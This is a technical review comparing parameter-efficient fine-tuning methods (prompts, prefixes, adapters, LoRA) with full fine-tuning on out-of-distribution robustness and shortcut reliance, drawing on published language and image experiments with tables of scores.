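Li and Liang trained models to turn small tables of facts into sentences. The training tables came from nine categories, such as monuments. To test the models on unfamiliar topics, they included five categories absent from training. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts.

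| Model | What training changed | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | everything | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | top two layers | 53.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | adapters, 3% | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | adapters, 0.1% | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | prefix, 0.1% | 62.9 | 45.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | everything | 65.3 | 43.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | prefix | 63.4 | 47.7 |

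With GPT-2 Medium, the prefix scored slightly lower than full fine-tuning on familiar categories but 17.9 points higher on new ones, the strongest result for restriction in these early experiments. With GPT-2 Large, the lead on new categories fell to 4.6 points, almost entirely because full fine-tuning improved. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the GPT-2 Medium result alone would exaggerate the benefit. Li and Liang also list a fully fine-tuned T5-large from earlier work. It scored 52.8 on the new categories, higher than any of the frozen GPT-2 models, so the choice of pretrained model mattered at least as much as the choice of what to freeze.

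Training only the top two layers gave the worst score on new categories, although it left most of the network frozen. Larger adapters beat smaller ones on both new and familiar categories. These results suggest that the benefit didn't come from training few parameters. The methods that did well all left every pretrained layer in place and added something to it.

Li and Liang found smaller gains in summarising news articles with BART, another pretrained language model. When trained on general news and tested on sports, the prefix scored 31.5 on ROUGE-L, also a measure of overlap, and full fine-tuning scored 30.3. But full fine-tuning scored higher, 37.3 to 36.1, when the training and test articles covered the same topics.

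Lester and colleagues tested their argument that freezing a model limits memorisation and shortcuts. They trained T5 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on six other question sets without further training. They report F1 scores, which measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Test set | Source of passages | Full fine-tuning | Learned prompt | Difference |
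|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | school textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | biomedical papers | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | film plots | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

The methods scored about the same on SQuAD, so the differences elsewhere are not due to one model being better at the task. The learned prompt was 2.0 points ahead on average across the six OOD sets, but 0.1 points behind when TextbookQA was excluded.

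Lester and colleagues point out that the prompt helped most where the shift was large, as with textbooks and biomedical text, and that DROP, where it did worst, takes its passages from Wikipedia, as SQuAD does. DuoRC fits this pattern less well, since film plots are also very different from encyclopedia articles, yet the prompt did worse than full fine-tuning there. A later comparison of 350 question-answering models found that training fewer parameters brought no general gain in robustness.

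They ran a second test on pairs of sentences, where the model must decide whether the two mean the same thing. One dataset, QQP, contains questions from Quora, and the other, MRPC, contains sentences from news articles. After training on Quora questions and testing on news, the prompt's accuracy was 76.3%, against 73.1% for full fine-tuning. In the other direction, the prompt had slightly higher accuracy than full fine-tuning (75.4% against 74.9%) but lower F1 (69.7 against 70.9).

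Lester and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning has too many free parameters and overfits the training task. That may be right, but overfitting is a different problem from relying on shortcuts. None of these datasets removes or reverses a known cue, so the gain on textbooks could come from less overfitting, less reliance on shortcuts, or something else about the format of textbook questions.

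### Memorising random word pairs

The first half of Lester and colleagues' argument, about memorisation, is easier to test directly. In *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) generated tasks of known kinds and trained T5-base on each. Some tasks used relations between words, such as antonyms, and others used facts, such as who someone's father was. The random tasks paired each word with another picked by chance, so the model could get a pair right only by memorising it.

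Full fine-tuning learned all 1,000 random pairs, typically after about 20,000 training updates. A learned prompt of 100 vectors had barely begun to get any right after 200,000 updates. Both methods learned antonyms and similar relations fastest and facts more slowly.

Statisticians have long used the ability to fit random labels to measure a method's capacity, the range of patterns it can fit. A method that can fit any labels may get its training examples right without learning anything that carries over to new ones. If it fits the real labels but cannot fit random ones, it has probably found a pattern that holds beyond the training examples. This is the usual reason for expecting a low-capacity method to overfit less.

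The number of parameters does not explain why the prompt failed. Each vector in T5-base has 768 numbers, so the prompt had 76,800. Picking one word out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so 1,000 pairs from a vocabulary of that size would need about 13,000 bits, far less than 76,800 numbers can hold. Gröger and colleagues' shift adapter, which can be even smaller, did learn an arbitrary table of words. It probably succeeded because it acts at every layer, whereas a prompt changes only the input and relies on the frozen model to turn that into the right answer for each word. The models and tables also differed between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

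Low capacity hurt performance on hard tasks. On new words, full fine-tuning averaged 46.9% on the simple tasks and the prompt 42.6%, a modest gap given how differently they memorised. On tasks that combine two relations, such as naming the occupation of someone's father, the averages were 39.5% and 28.1%. On tasks that required processing whole sequences of words, they were 21.5% and 11.5%. With only 32 training examples, the methods were about level on all three kinds of task.

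A shortcut is a simple rule that covers many examples at once, so using it takes very little capacity, unlike storing a list of random pairs. A prompt that cannot store 1,000 arbitrary pairs may still make a model rely on a single word.

Li and colleagues also trained models on an equal mixture of two relations, so that either of two answers could be correct for the same word, and then looked at which answer the models preferred for new words. Models gave more probability to the relation that was easier to learn, whether they were trained with full fine-tuning or learned prompts. When the mixture was antonyms and entailments (snoring entails sleeping, for example), models gave antonyms 13% of the probability on average and entailments 8%. Both answers are legitimate, but the preference resembles simplicity bias, and freezing the model did not remove it.

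### A bound on stability

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tried to explain mathematically why training few parameters should help. They call a fine-tuned model p-sparse if at most a share p of its parameters differ from their pretrained values. Adapters and LoRA add new parameters, but they fit this definition if one treats the added parameters as already present in the pretrained model, with values that leave its output unchanged.

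Let θ⁰ be the pretrained parameters, θ the current ones, and M a mask that selects the parameters training may change. Freezing the rest means requiring

‖(I − M)(θ − θ⁰)‖² = 0.

Fu and colleagues replace this strict requirement with a penalty and study the problem of minimising

L(θ) + ‖(I − M)(θ − θ⁰)‖²,

where L is the error on the training data. The second term is a regulariser, since it charges for every movement of a parameter outside the mask. The minimum of this penalised problem is never higher than the minimum with strict freezing.

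They then ask how stable the result is. Suppose someone removes one example zᵢ from a training set S of n examples and trains again on the remainder, Sⁱ. A stable method gives nearly the same error on zᵢ either way, which means it had not simply memorised that example. With A(S) for the parameters that training produces and ℓ for the error on one example, the theorem states that, on average,

|ℓ(A(Sⁱ), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)| ≤ 2ρ² / ((Λ_min + 2(1 − p)) n).

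Here ρ limits how fast the error can change as the parameters move, and Λ_min is the smallest curvature of the training error at the solution. A smaller p makes the denominator larger and the bound tighter.

The term 2(1 − p) comes from averaging over masks. If one picks the frozen parameters at random, the penalty falls on each parameter with probability 1 − p, so the average penalty is (1 − p)‖θ − θ⁰‖², which adds a curvature of 2(1 − p) in every direction. The theorem therefore describes a model with a soft pull on every parameter towards its starting value. A real adapter has no such pull on the parameters it trains, so it is unclear how well the theorem applies to adapters.

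The theorem also assumes that the error surface curves upwards or is flat in every direction at the solution, and that removing one example changes the solution only slightly. The second assumption is already a kind of stability, and training a neural network twice can produce quite different solutions.

Even taken at face value, the bound is nearly the same for all small modules. If Λ_min is zero, it equals 2ρ²/n when half the parameters are trainable, about 1.05ρ²/n at 5% and about 1.005ρ²/n at 0.5%. Reducing the trainable share from 5% to 0.5% therefore lowers the bound by less than 5%.

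From stability, Fu and colleagues derive a limit on generalisation. With probability 1 − δ, and for some constant C,

test error ≤ training error + √((C² + 24Cρ² / (Λ_min + 2(1 − p))) / (2nδ)).

The bound limits the gap between training error and ID test error, which is the average error on examples from the same distribution as the training data. It has no term for a change in the data. A network that identifies cows by the grass is stable in this sense, because removing one photograph leaves thousands of others with grass in them. Its ID test error is as low as its training error, but it fails to recognise cows on a beach. The bound also doesn't depend on what the model learned in pretraining, although the argument for restriction starts from that knowledge. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Deconvolution in Subspace* (2025) still cites the same bound as a reason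 to expect stability from a more compressed module.

Fu and colleagues tested nine restricted methods on seven language tasks with RoBERTa-base, each with 0.5% of the parameters trainable and ten random seeds. Five of the nine beat full fine-tuning's average of 74.8. Adapters reached 76.0 and LoRA 75.1. The best was their own method, which chooses parameters using the task data and reached 77.1. The worst scored 72.7. All nine had the same p, so the bound cannot explain the spread of more than four points. In this experiment, training a random choice of parameters averaged slightly lower than full fine-tuning, 74.55 against 74.78, although Fu and colleagues write that it did better.

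Six of the nine methods varied less across seeds than full fine-tuning. In a version closer to the theorem, where each run left out a random 10% of the training data, six of the nine again varied less. When Fu and colleagues gradually shrank the trainable share of their own method from 2% to 0.02%, scores became more stable at first, then dropped sharply and became erratic because the model could no longer fit the training data.

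### Adapters against full fine-tuning on images

The regularising effect seems clearer in a recent comparison on images. *AdapterTune* (Khazem, 2026) added adapters to three frozen vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and compared them with full fine-tuning on five datasets. The adapters initially output zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model. They did better than full fine-tuning in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, with at most about 1.4% as many trainable parameters. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the largest model scored 91.2% with adapters and 80.7% with full fine-tuning.

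Full fine-tuning beat the adapters by 1.2 to 4.6 points on house numbers (SVHN) and food (Food101) with the two smaller models, and by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 with the smallest. Khazem counts only the four losses on SVHN and Food101, and calls these datasets domain-shifted, meaning that they differ from ImageNet. Within each task, the training and test images come from the same source, so all 15 comparisons are in-distribution. They bear on whether pretraining supplied the features a task needs (step 1 of the argument), and the losses are consistent with the idea that a small module struggles when it did not. Quadrupling the adapters' rank closed about half the gap on SVHN for the middle-sized model.

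Khazem attributes the wins to regularisation, since full fine-tuning had gaps of 11 to 13 points between training and test accuracy and adapters had gaps of about 2. But he trained every method with the same recipe, including a learning rate of 0.001. He tried other learning rates for the adapters on CIFAR-10 and found they made little difference. He reports no such search for full fine-tuning, which is usually more sensitive to the learning rate. In He and colleagues' language experiments, full fine-tuning became unreliable at a rate 25 times lower than Khazem's. Vision transformers may tolerate higher rates, but Khazem's own results suggest that his did not.

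On photographs of cat and dog breeds, the largest model scored 86.6% with full fine-tuning and 93.3% with only a new last layer trained. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of the data the models were pretrained on, all three models scored lower with full fine-tuning than with only a new last layer trained, the largest by 9.5 points. The largest model also scored lower than the middle-sized one on CIFAR-10 and on food images when both were fully fine-tuned, though it scored higher on both datasets when their features were frozen. A learning rate high enough to damage pretrained features would produce all of these results.

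Adapters might keep part of their lead over full fine-tuning with a well-tuned learning rate, particularly on the smaller datasets. Testing that would require a separate learning-rate search for full fine-tuning. When Kumar and colleagues ran such a search, full fine-tuning did better on in-distribution images, on average, than training only a new last layer.

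## A comparison of 350 question-answering models

The gains in the early language experiments came from a handful of models, each tested on a few datasets. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) adapted language models to SQuAD in many different ways and tested over 350 models on 15 other question sets. They found no noticeable difference in robustness between the restricted methods (two kinds of adapter, prefix tuning and LoRA) and full fine-tuning. For text, this is the broadest evidence against the conclusion of the argument for restriction (step 5).

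### Effective robustness

A higher OOD score may only mean that a model is better at the task overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted data, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher OOD score but loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses 5.

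To separate the two effects, they plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models and found that ID accuracy almost completely determined accuracy on ImageNetV2. They fitted a baseline β to these models, which gives the OOD accuracy to expect at each level of ID accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

The baseline is a straight line only when both accuracies are converted to logits, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Percentages stop at 0 and 100, so equal steps in percentage points do not mean equal progress. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and is about as large a step on the logit scale as going from 50% to 68%. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that their accuracies lie much closer to a straight line when plotted on a scale of this kind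 than as raw percentages.

Here is an invented example. Suppose the baseline is

logit(OOD) = 0.8 · logit(ID) − 0.3.

A fully fine-tuned model scores 90% ID. The logit of 90% is 2.197, so the baseline gives 0.8 × 2.197 − 0.3 = 1.458, which converts back to 81.1% OOD. A model with adapters scores 92% ID, for which the baseline gives 83.9% OOD. Suppose both models score exactly their baseline values OOD, and a third model had no training on the task.

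| Invented model | ID | OOD | OOD expected from ID | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 90.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 0 |
| Adapters | 92.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 0 |
| No task training | 75.0 | 70.0 | 64.1 | +5.9 |

The adapter model beats the fully fine-tuned one by 2.8 points OOD, but both lie on the line, so any other change that raised ID accuracy to 92% would have brought the same gain. The third model is the only one in the table with effective robustness, but it also has the worst OOD score. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful method should also have relative robustness, meaning that it raises OOD accuracy compared with the same model without the method.

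Miller and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, changing the amount of regularisation, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the line rather than off it. These models were not pretrained, so they had no general features to lose. The measure also works only where models fall on a line. They did not for images of tissue from different hospitals, where models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

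### The test on SQuAD

Awadalla and colleagues used SQuAD as the ID dataset. Four of the 15 OOD sets imitate it with passages from new Wikipedia articles, Reddit, the *New York Times* and Amazon reviews. The others include school exams, trivia, film plots and medical articles. The models had 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The scores are F1, averaged over the 15 sets.

Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned models in two formats. In span prediction, the model gets a new last layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. In prompt form, the model keeps its pretrained output layer and generates the answer as text. They compared the restricted methods with a baseline of fully fine-tuned models, and in both formats the results fell among those for full fine-tuning.

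Few other differences between the models affected their effective robustness either. Different architectures fell on the same line when fine-tuned with span prediction, and size made little difference among BERT and GPT-2 models. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, did not improve it here.

Awadalla and colleagues judged the restricted methods from a scatter plot without estimating the size of any difference, so they could have missed an advantage of about a point. Most fine-tuned models were trained only once, although six runs of RoBERTa-large differed very little in effective robustness.

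Training length also differed between the methods. For span prediction, full fine-tuning made 2 passes through SQuAD at a learning rate of 0.00003. The restricted methods made 15 passes at 0.0001, and the experimenters kept the checkpoint with the best ID score. Adapters usually need higher rates and longer training, so this is a fair test of the methods as people use them, but a poorer test of freezing itself. If long training on a task reduces robustness, the extra passes could have cancelled a benefit from the frozen weights.

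### What departed from the line

Three ways of using a model did produce effective robustness. In zero-shot use, the model answers without having seen any SQuAD examples. In-context learning puts one or four solved examples in the model's input and changes no parameters. Few-shot fine-tuning trained the model on 16 to 1,024 examples, and it helped mainly when those examples were in prompt form.

| How the model was adapted | Parameters that change | SQuAD examples | Position relative to the baseline |
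|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, new last layer | all | whole training set | on it |
| Adapters, prefix tuning, LoRA | few | whole training set | no noticeable difference from full fine-tuning |
| Few-shot fine-tuning, new last layer | all | 16 to 1,024 | close to it |
| Few-shot fine-tuning, prompt form | all | 16 to 1,024 | above |
| In-context learning | none | 1 or 4 in the input | well above |
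| Zero-shot use | none | none | well above |

Whenever few-shot fine-tuning was done in prompt form, it was more robust than LoRA on the whole training set, although it can change every parameter. We would expect the opposite if the number of trainable parameters were what mattered. Methods that train a tiny share of the parameters also did not fall between full fine-tuning and the two methods that change none, in-context learning and zero-shot use. They should have done so if restricting parameter changes explained how those two methods performed.

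The amount of task training is a better candidate. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, two models with more than a billion parameters, effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024. The number of passes over the examples stayed at ten, so the larger sets also meant up to 64 times as much training, and it is unclear whether new examples or additional updates caused the drop.

The match with pretraining also matters, because few-shot models with a new last layer stayed close to the baseline even though they were fine-tuned on just as few SQuAD examples as the prompt-form models. A new layer starts with random weights and has to learn to mark answers from those few examples, while fine-tuning in prompt form only has to adjust some existing ability to answer questions. Awadalla and colleagues also describe prompt-form fine-tuning in general as more robust than span prediction,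 though their summary lists only the few-shot version as an exception to the trend.

Feature distortion could explain part of this, because a randomly initialised last layer makes it worse and Tomihari and Sato's results suggest that LoRA does not prevent it. But restricted methods in prompt form had no such layer, and they were no more robust than full fine-tuning in the same form.

Image models provide a cleaner test of training length. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass while they fine-tuned pretrained image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It rose to a peak, then faded, and on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 it was gone by the end. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness. While it faded in the pretrained networks, their accuracy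 still rose both ID and OOD, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline for models of the same ID accuracy.

Andreassen and colleagues saw the same pattern whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer, so freezing the features did not preserve effective robustness. They also plotted published results for CLIP on ImageNetV2, where the zero-shot model was well above the line and a linear probe on the same frozen features was on it. ImageNetV2 was also an exception to probing's lead in the comparison on ten image shifts. On two larger shifts, Andreassen and colleagues found that a fully trained network kept some of its effective robustness, so the result also depends on the shift.

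The learning rate seems to matter as well as the length of training. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports that a larger learning rate improves accuracy on the target task but can greatly reduce accuracy under distribution shift.

### Two cautions about robust zero-shot models

Prompt form also has an advantage in small samples on other language tasks, but it fades as the number of examples grows. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether a review is positive. They tuned the settings separately for each number of examples and compared models at equal in-distribution accuracy. Prompt form gave higher average robustness with few examples, but made essentially no difference by about 1,000 examples for the sentence task and 130 for the review task.

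The OOD accuracy of models used zero-shot was on or below the trend for models fine-tuned in prompt form, even though only the fine-tuned models had trained on ID data. This counts against a simple rule that every task example used in training reduces robustness.

Part of the zero-shot advantage on SQuAD may also come from how researchers calculate effective robustness. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that a test set is ID only for models trained on matching data. A model trained on other data scores lower on that set, so the baseline predicts a lower OOD score for it and the model looks robust.

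Shi and colleagues showed this with models trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10.2, another copy of CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the only ID test, the models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points. When the researchers predicted OOD accuracy from both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet accuracy, the average fell to 0.6 points. They also compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the web. Each group looked more robust when the ID test came from the other group's training data.

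Zero-shot and in-context models also have not learned SQuAD's conventions, such as how much of a phrase counts as the answer, so their distance above the line probably overstates their advantage. The best SQuAD model and the best in-context model had similar OOD scores, but the SQuAD model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. The comparison between restricted methods and full fine-tuning does not have this problem, since both trained on SQuAD.

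### The earlier gains from learned prompts

Awadalla and colleagues cite Lester and colleagues as a reason to expect frozen models to be more robust. Their 15 datasets include all six on which Lester and colleagues' learned prompt had been 2.0 points ahead of full fine-tuning, yet they found no such lead. Their use of effective robustness, which adjusts for SQuAD scores, does not explain the difference. The prompt and full fine-tuning had almost identical SQuAD scores, so the adjustment would not reduce the prompt's lead.

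Averaging explains more, because nearly all of the earlier lead came from one dataset, the school textbooks. If the other nine datasets showed no difference, the average lead over all 15 would shrink to 0.8 points, too small to see in a scatter plot of hundreds of models. Awadalla and colleagues also plotted each dataset separately and found that most resembled the average, but a gain on one dataset for one kind of model could still be real.

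Awadalla and colleagues also tested prefix tuning but not the input-only prompts that Lester and colleagues used. Those prompts can barely memorise anything and might protect a model in a way that LoRA does not. Li and Liang found gains on new topics, and He and colleagues found gains in new languages, but both used other tasks, so a null result on English question answering does not contradict them. It does mean that nobody should expect restriction to produce such gains in general.

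The null result covers only models fine-tuned on SQuAD, whose passages come mainly from Wikipedia, and only the task of answering a question about a passage. The models date from 2022 or earlier, whereas many models that developers fine-tune today have already had extensive training in answering questions. The 15 datasets, like the six in the earlier test, do not isolate a known shortcut, so the comparison does not test whether restricted models rely less on shortcuts.

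### Comparisons since 2022

Later comparisons do not show a consistent advantage for either approach, and they differ too much from the SQuAD experiment to count as replications.

The clearest result in favour of restriction comes from CLIP. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on 100 ImageNet images per class, carefully tuning each method's settings, and tested it on four shifted versions of ImageNet. The restricted methods kept more of CLIP's accuracy on the shifted images than full fine-tuning did.

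That advantage disappeared when Mai and colleagues averaged the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of the original CLIP. Averaging helped the restricted methods too, but the fully fine-tuned model then outperformed them on ImageNet and under shift. Full fine-tuning had evidently learned something useful that the small modules had not, and averaging recovered the robustness it had lost.

In a larger image study, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods and found little difference among the methods that change more than the last layer. To measure OOD accuracy, they trained a vision transformer on one of DomainNet's six styles of picture and tested it on the others. Full fine-tuning had the highest OOD accuracy, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. The other five methods, which included LoRA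 and adapters, gave similar results to one another.

These are raw accuracies, taken from the best point in each run, so they do not measure effective robustness. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues observed that OOD accuracy closely followed ID accuracy during training, much as it did across the question-answering models. Probing's poor result is the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found on DomainNet, perhaps because the pretrained models differed. Kumar and colleagues used CLIP, which was trained on many kinds of picture. The later study used a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and that network's features may suit sketches and clip art less well.

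Adversarial examples are inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes, so they test something different from natural shifts. In the same image study, adapting the attention layers usually balanced accuracy and resistance to such attacks better than full fine-tuning did. For language tasks, by contrast, *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025) compares the methods on 15 datasets and 11 adversarial ones, and reports a clear advantage for full fine-tuning on the adversarial sets. Restricted methods matched or beat it on some ordinary benchmarks but not on complex tasks. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning also did better when training examples were very scarce, although that is where one would most expect it to overfit.

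There is less evidence for models that take both images and text. The main comparison, by Huang and colleagues, used LoRA for every method, so it ranks ways of applying LoRA but cannot show whether LoRA is more robust than full fine-tuning. PaliGemma's average OOD score rose after LoRA training, on both the nearer and the most distant test sets, and *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) also reports no drop in OOD performance for the same model. But the original model scored only 54.4% on the ID questions, so it had much to learn about the task, and large gains from learning it would make any loss of robustness hard to see.

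## Images with a built-in shortcut

The question-answering comparison did not show whether restricted models rely less on shortcuts. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested this directly in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* by planting a shortcut in their training images. A linear probe on frozen features was far less affected by the shortcut than a fully fine-tuned model. But pretrained features can contain shortcuts too, and a new last layer will use them if doing so improves the fit to the training data.

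### Domino images

Each training image is a "domino" that joins a photograph from CIFAR-10 to a handwritten digit from MNIST. The photograph determines the label. Each class has its own digit (2 for birds, for example), which matches the photograph's class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, depending on the version. A network can therefore label almost every training image correctly by recognising the digit, which is much easier than recognising a small photograph.

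Shah and colleagues introduced such images in 2020, pairing the digit 0 with cars and the digit 1 with trucks. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change the prediction. Trivedi and colleagues used all ten classes and started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2.

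The OOD test used photographs from STL instead of CIFAR-10. The randomised test also gave each photograph a random digit, which matches it only 10% of the time. A network that recognises the photographs should score about the same with matching and random digits, so a large drop with random digits means the network was relying on the digit.

| Digit matches in training | Method | OOD, matching digits | OOD, random digits | Drop (points) |
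|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Linear probing | 91.6 | 79.1 | 12 |
| 95% | Full fine-tuning | 98.1 | 60.2 | 38 |
| 95% | Probing then fine-tuning | 97.9 | 84.2 | 14 |
| 99% | Linear probing | 93.9 | 78.6 | 15 |
| 99% | Full fine-tuning | 99.3 | 36.3 | 63 |
| 99% | Probing then fine-tuning | 94.8 | 78.1 | 17 |
| 100% | Linear probing | 95.1 | 77.0 | 18 |
| 100% | Full fine-tuning | 97.9 | 27.0 | 71 |
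| 100% | Probing then fine-tuning | 95.9 | 75.5 | 20 |

Every method scored at least 97% on new CIFAR-10 dominoes with matching digits, so an ordinary in-distribution test would not have shown the differences that appeared with random digits. When the digit had always matched in training, full fine-tuning fell to 27.0% on random digits, while probing still scored 77.0%. Probing was also best when the digit matched in 99% of training images, but there its lead over the combined method was only half a point, averaged over three runs.

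At 95%, probing then fine-tuning scored five points higher than probing alone. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that some change to the features helps when the shortcut is not too reliable. When the digits were random, the combined method lost about as much as probing did, which suggests that it relied on the digit no less. It seems instead to have become better at recognising the photographs.

How often the digit misleads probably matters as well. In a set of 50,000 images, a 95% match leaves 2,500 exceptions, a 99% match leaves 500, and a perfect match leaves none. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a network adopts a more complicated rule only when the rule explains enough extra data to justify its complexity. They predict, and confirm on partly synthetic data, that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features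 as the training set grows. If the digit always matches, though, enlarging the training set adds no exceptions.

Pretraining made a large difference even without freezing. Networks that started from random weights scored 18.2%, 12.0% and 10.6% with random digits, where guessing gives 10%. This supports step 1 of the argument, that pretraining supplies useful features.

The test also favours frozen features. ImageNet consists of photographs of objects, so a network pretrained on it should already separate birds from trucks well, but digits much less well. The digit shortcut is therefore probably harder to read from the frozen features than the right answer. A shortcut such as grass behind a cow is different, because pretraining on photographs also teaches a network about grass.

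### Simplicity bias and feature distortion

Trivedi and colleagues attribute full fine-tuning's reliance on the digit to simplicity bias, a model's tendency to rely on the simplest predictive feature. Following Shah and colleagues, they measure a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes. A single straight boundary can separate images of 0 from images of 1, but separating small photographs of cars from those of trucks takes a more complicated boundary.

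Feature distortion, by contrast, can harm a model even when the data contain no shortcut. In Kumar and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the training data gave no information about the second input. Dominoes contain plenty of information about both the photograph and the digit. Both predict the label, and the network comes to depend on the easier one.

The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Fitting the head well before fine-tuning should help if the problem is distortion. It may not help if the problem is simplicity bias, because the head may already rely on the digit. The head would then make few errors on the training data, so fine-tuning would do little to make the model use the photograph.

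Trivedi and colleagues therefore changed the probing stage to discourage simple solutions. In two versions, they disturbed the features during probing so that the head had to give stable or confident answers despite the disturbance. In a third, they averaged several sparse heads. After fine-tuning, all three versions scored at least two points higher than the ordinary combined method on dominoes with random digits.

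On plain CIFAR-10, one of the probe versions with disturbed features raised average OOD accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0%. The features ended up about as far from their pretrained state either way, with similarity scores of 0.784 and 0.785 (where 1 means unchanged), so less distortion cannot explain the gain. On Living-17, the same change to the probe made almost no difference.

Simplicity bias sometimes helps. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), fine-tuned CLIP models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on out-of-distribution data, while more complex models resisted adversarial attacks better. The bias can also be changed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing a network's activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, can steer the network towards either the digits or the photographs in images of this kind,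 although this did not remove shortcut learning completely.

### Corruptions, calibration and anomalies

Trivedi and colleagues also compared the three methods on ordinary images without a planted digit. They measured accuracy on OOD images, corrupted images (with blur or noise, for example) and adversarial examples. They also tested anomaly detection, in which the model had to tell normal images from unrelated ones such as random noise. A score of 1 on this test is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

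| Dataset | Method | OOD | Corrupted images | Adversarial examples | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 81.9 | 69.1 | 0.0 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full fine-tuning | 87.5 | 74.3 | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Probing then fine-tuning | 86.8 | 69.2 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| DomainNet | Linear probing | 80.1 | 60.2 | 17.7 | 0.87 |
| DomainNet | Full fine-tuning | 45.2 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 0.88 |
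| DomainNet | Probing then fine-tuning | 79.9 | 63.4 | 19.3 | 0.90 |
| Living-17 | Linear probing | 81.2 | 70.1 | 23.5 | 0.99 |
| Living-17 | Full fine-tuning | 71.7 | 70.1 | 15.6 | 0.98 |
| Living-17 | Probing then fine-tuning | 82.6 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.99 |

No method was best throughout. Probing then fine-tuning had the best average rank, but full fine-tuning was better on every measure in the table for CIFAR-10. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning was much worse on out-of-distribution images but much better on adversarial ones.

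Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, did not improve with accuracy either. On the OOD images of Living-17, the combined method was the most accurate but had the largest calibration error, at about 13 percentage points, compared with about 9 for probing and about 7 for full fine-tuning. Someone who needs to know when a model is likely to be wrong might therefore prefer full fine-tuning, even though it was the least accurate of the three.

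### The disagreement over CIFAR-10

The Living-17 and DomainNet results agree with those of Kumar and colleagues, who also found probing ahead of full fine-tuning OOD. The CIFAR-10 results agree only in part. Trivedi and colleagues found full fine-tuning ahead of probing on both STL (89.6% against 81.9%) and CIFAR-10.1 (85.5% against 81.9%), while Kumar and colleagues found it ahead on CIFAR-10.1 but behind on STL.

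Both teams used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, so the choice of pretrained model does not explain the conflict. Their probes were also about equally accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, at 91.4% and 91.8%. The fully fine-tuned models differed more. Trivedi and colleagues' model was less accurate on CIFAR-10, at 95.4% against 97.3%, but scored at least 85.5% on STL. Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned checkpoint, which scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, scored only 81.8% on STL.

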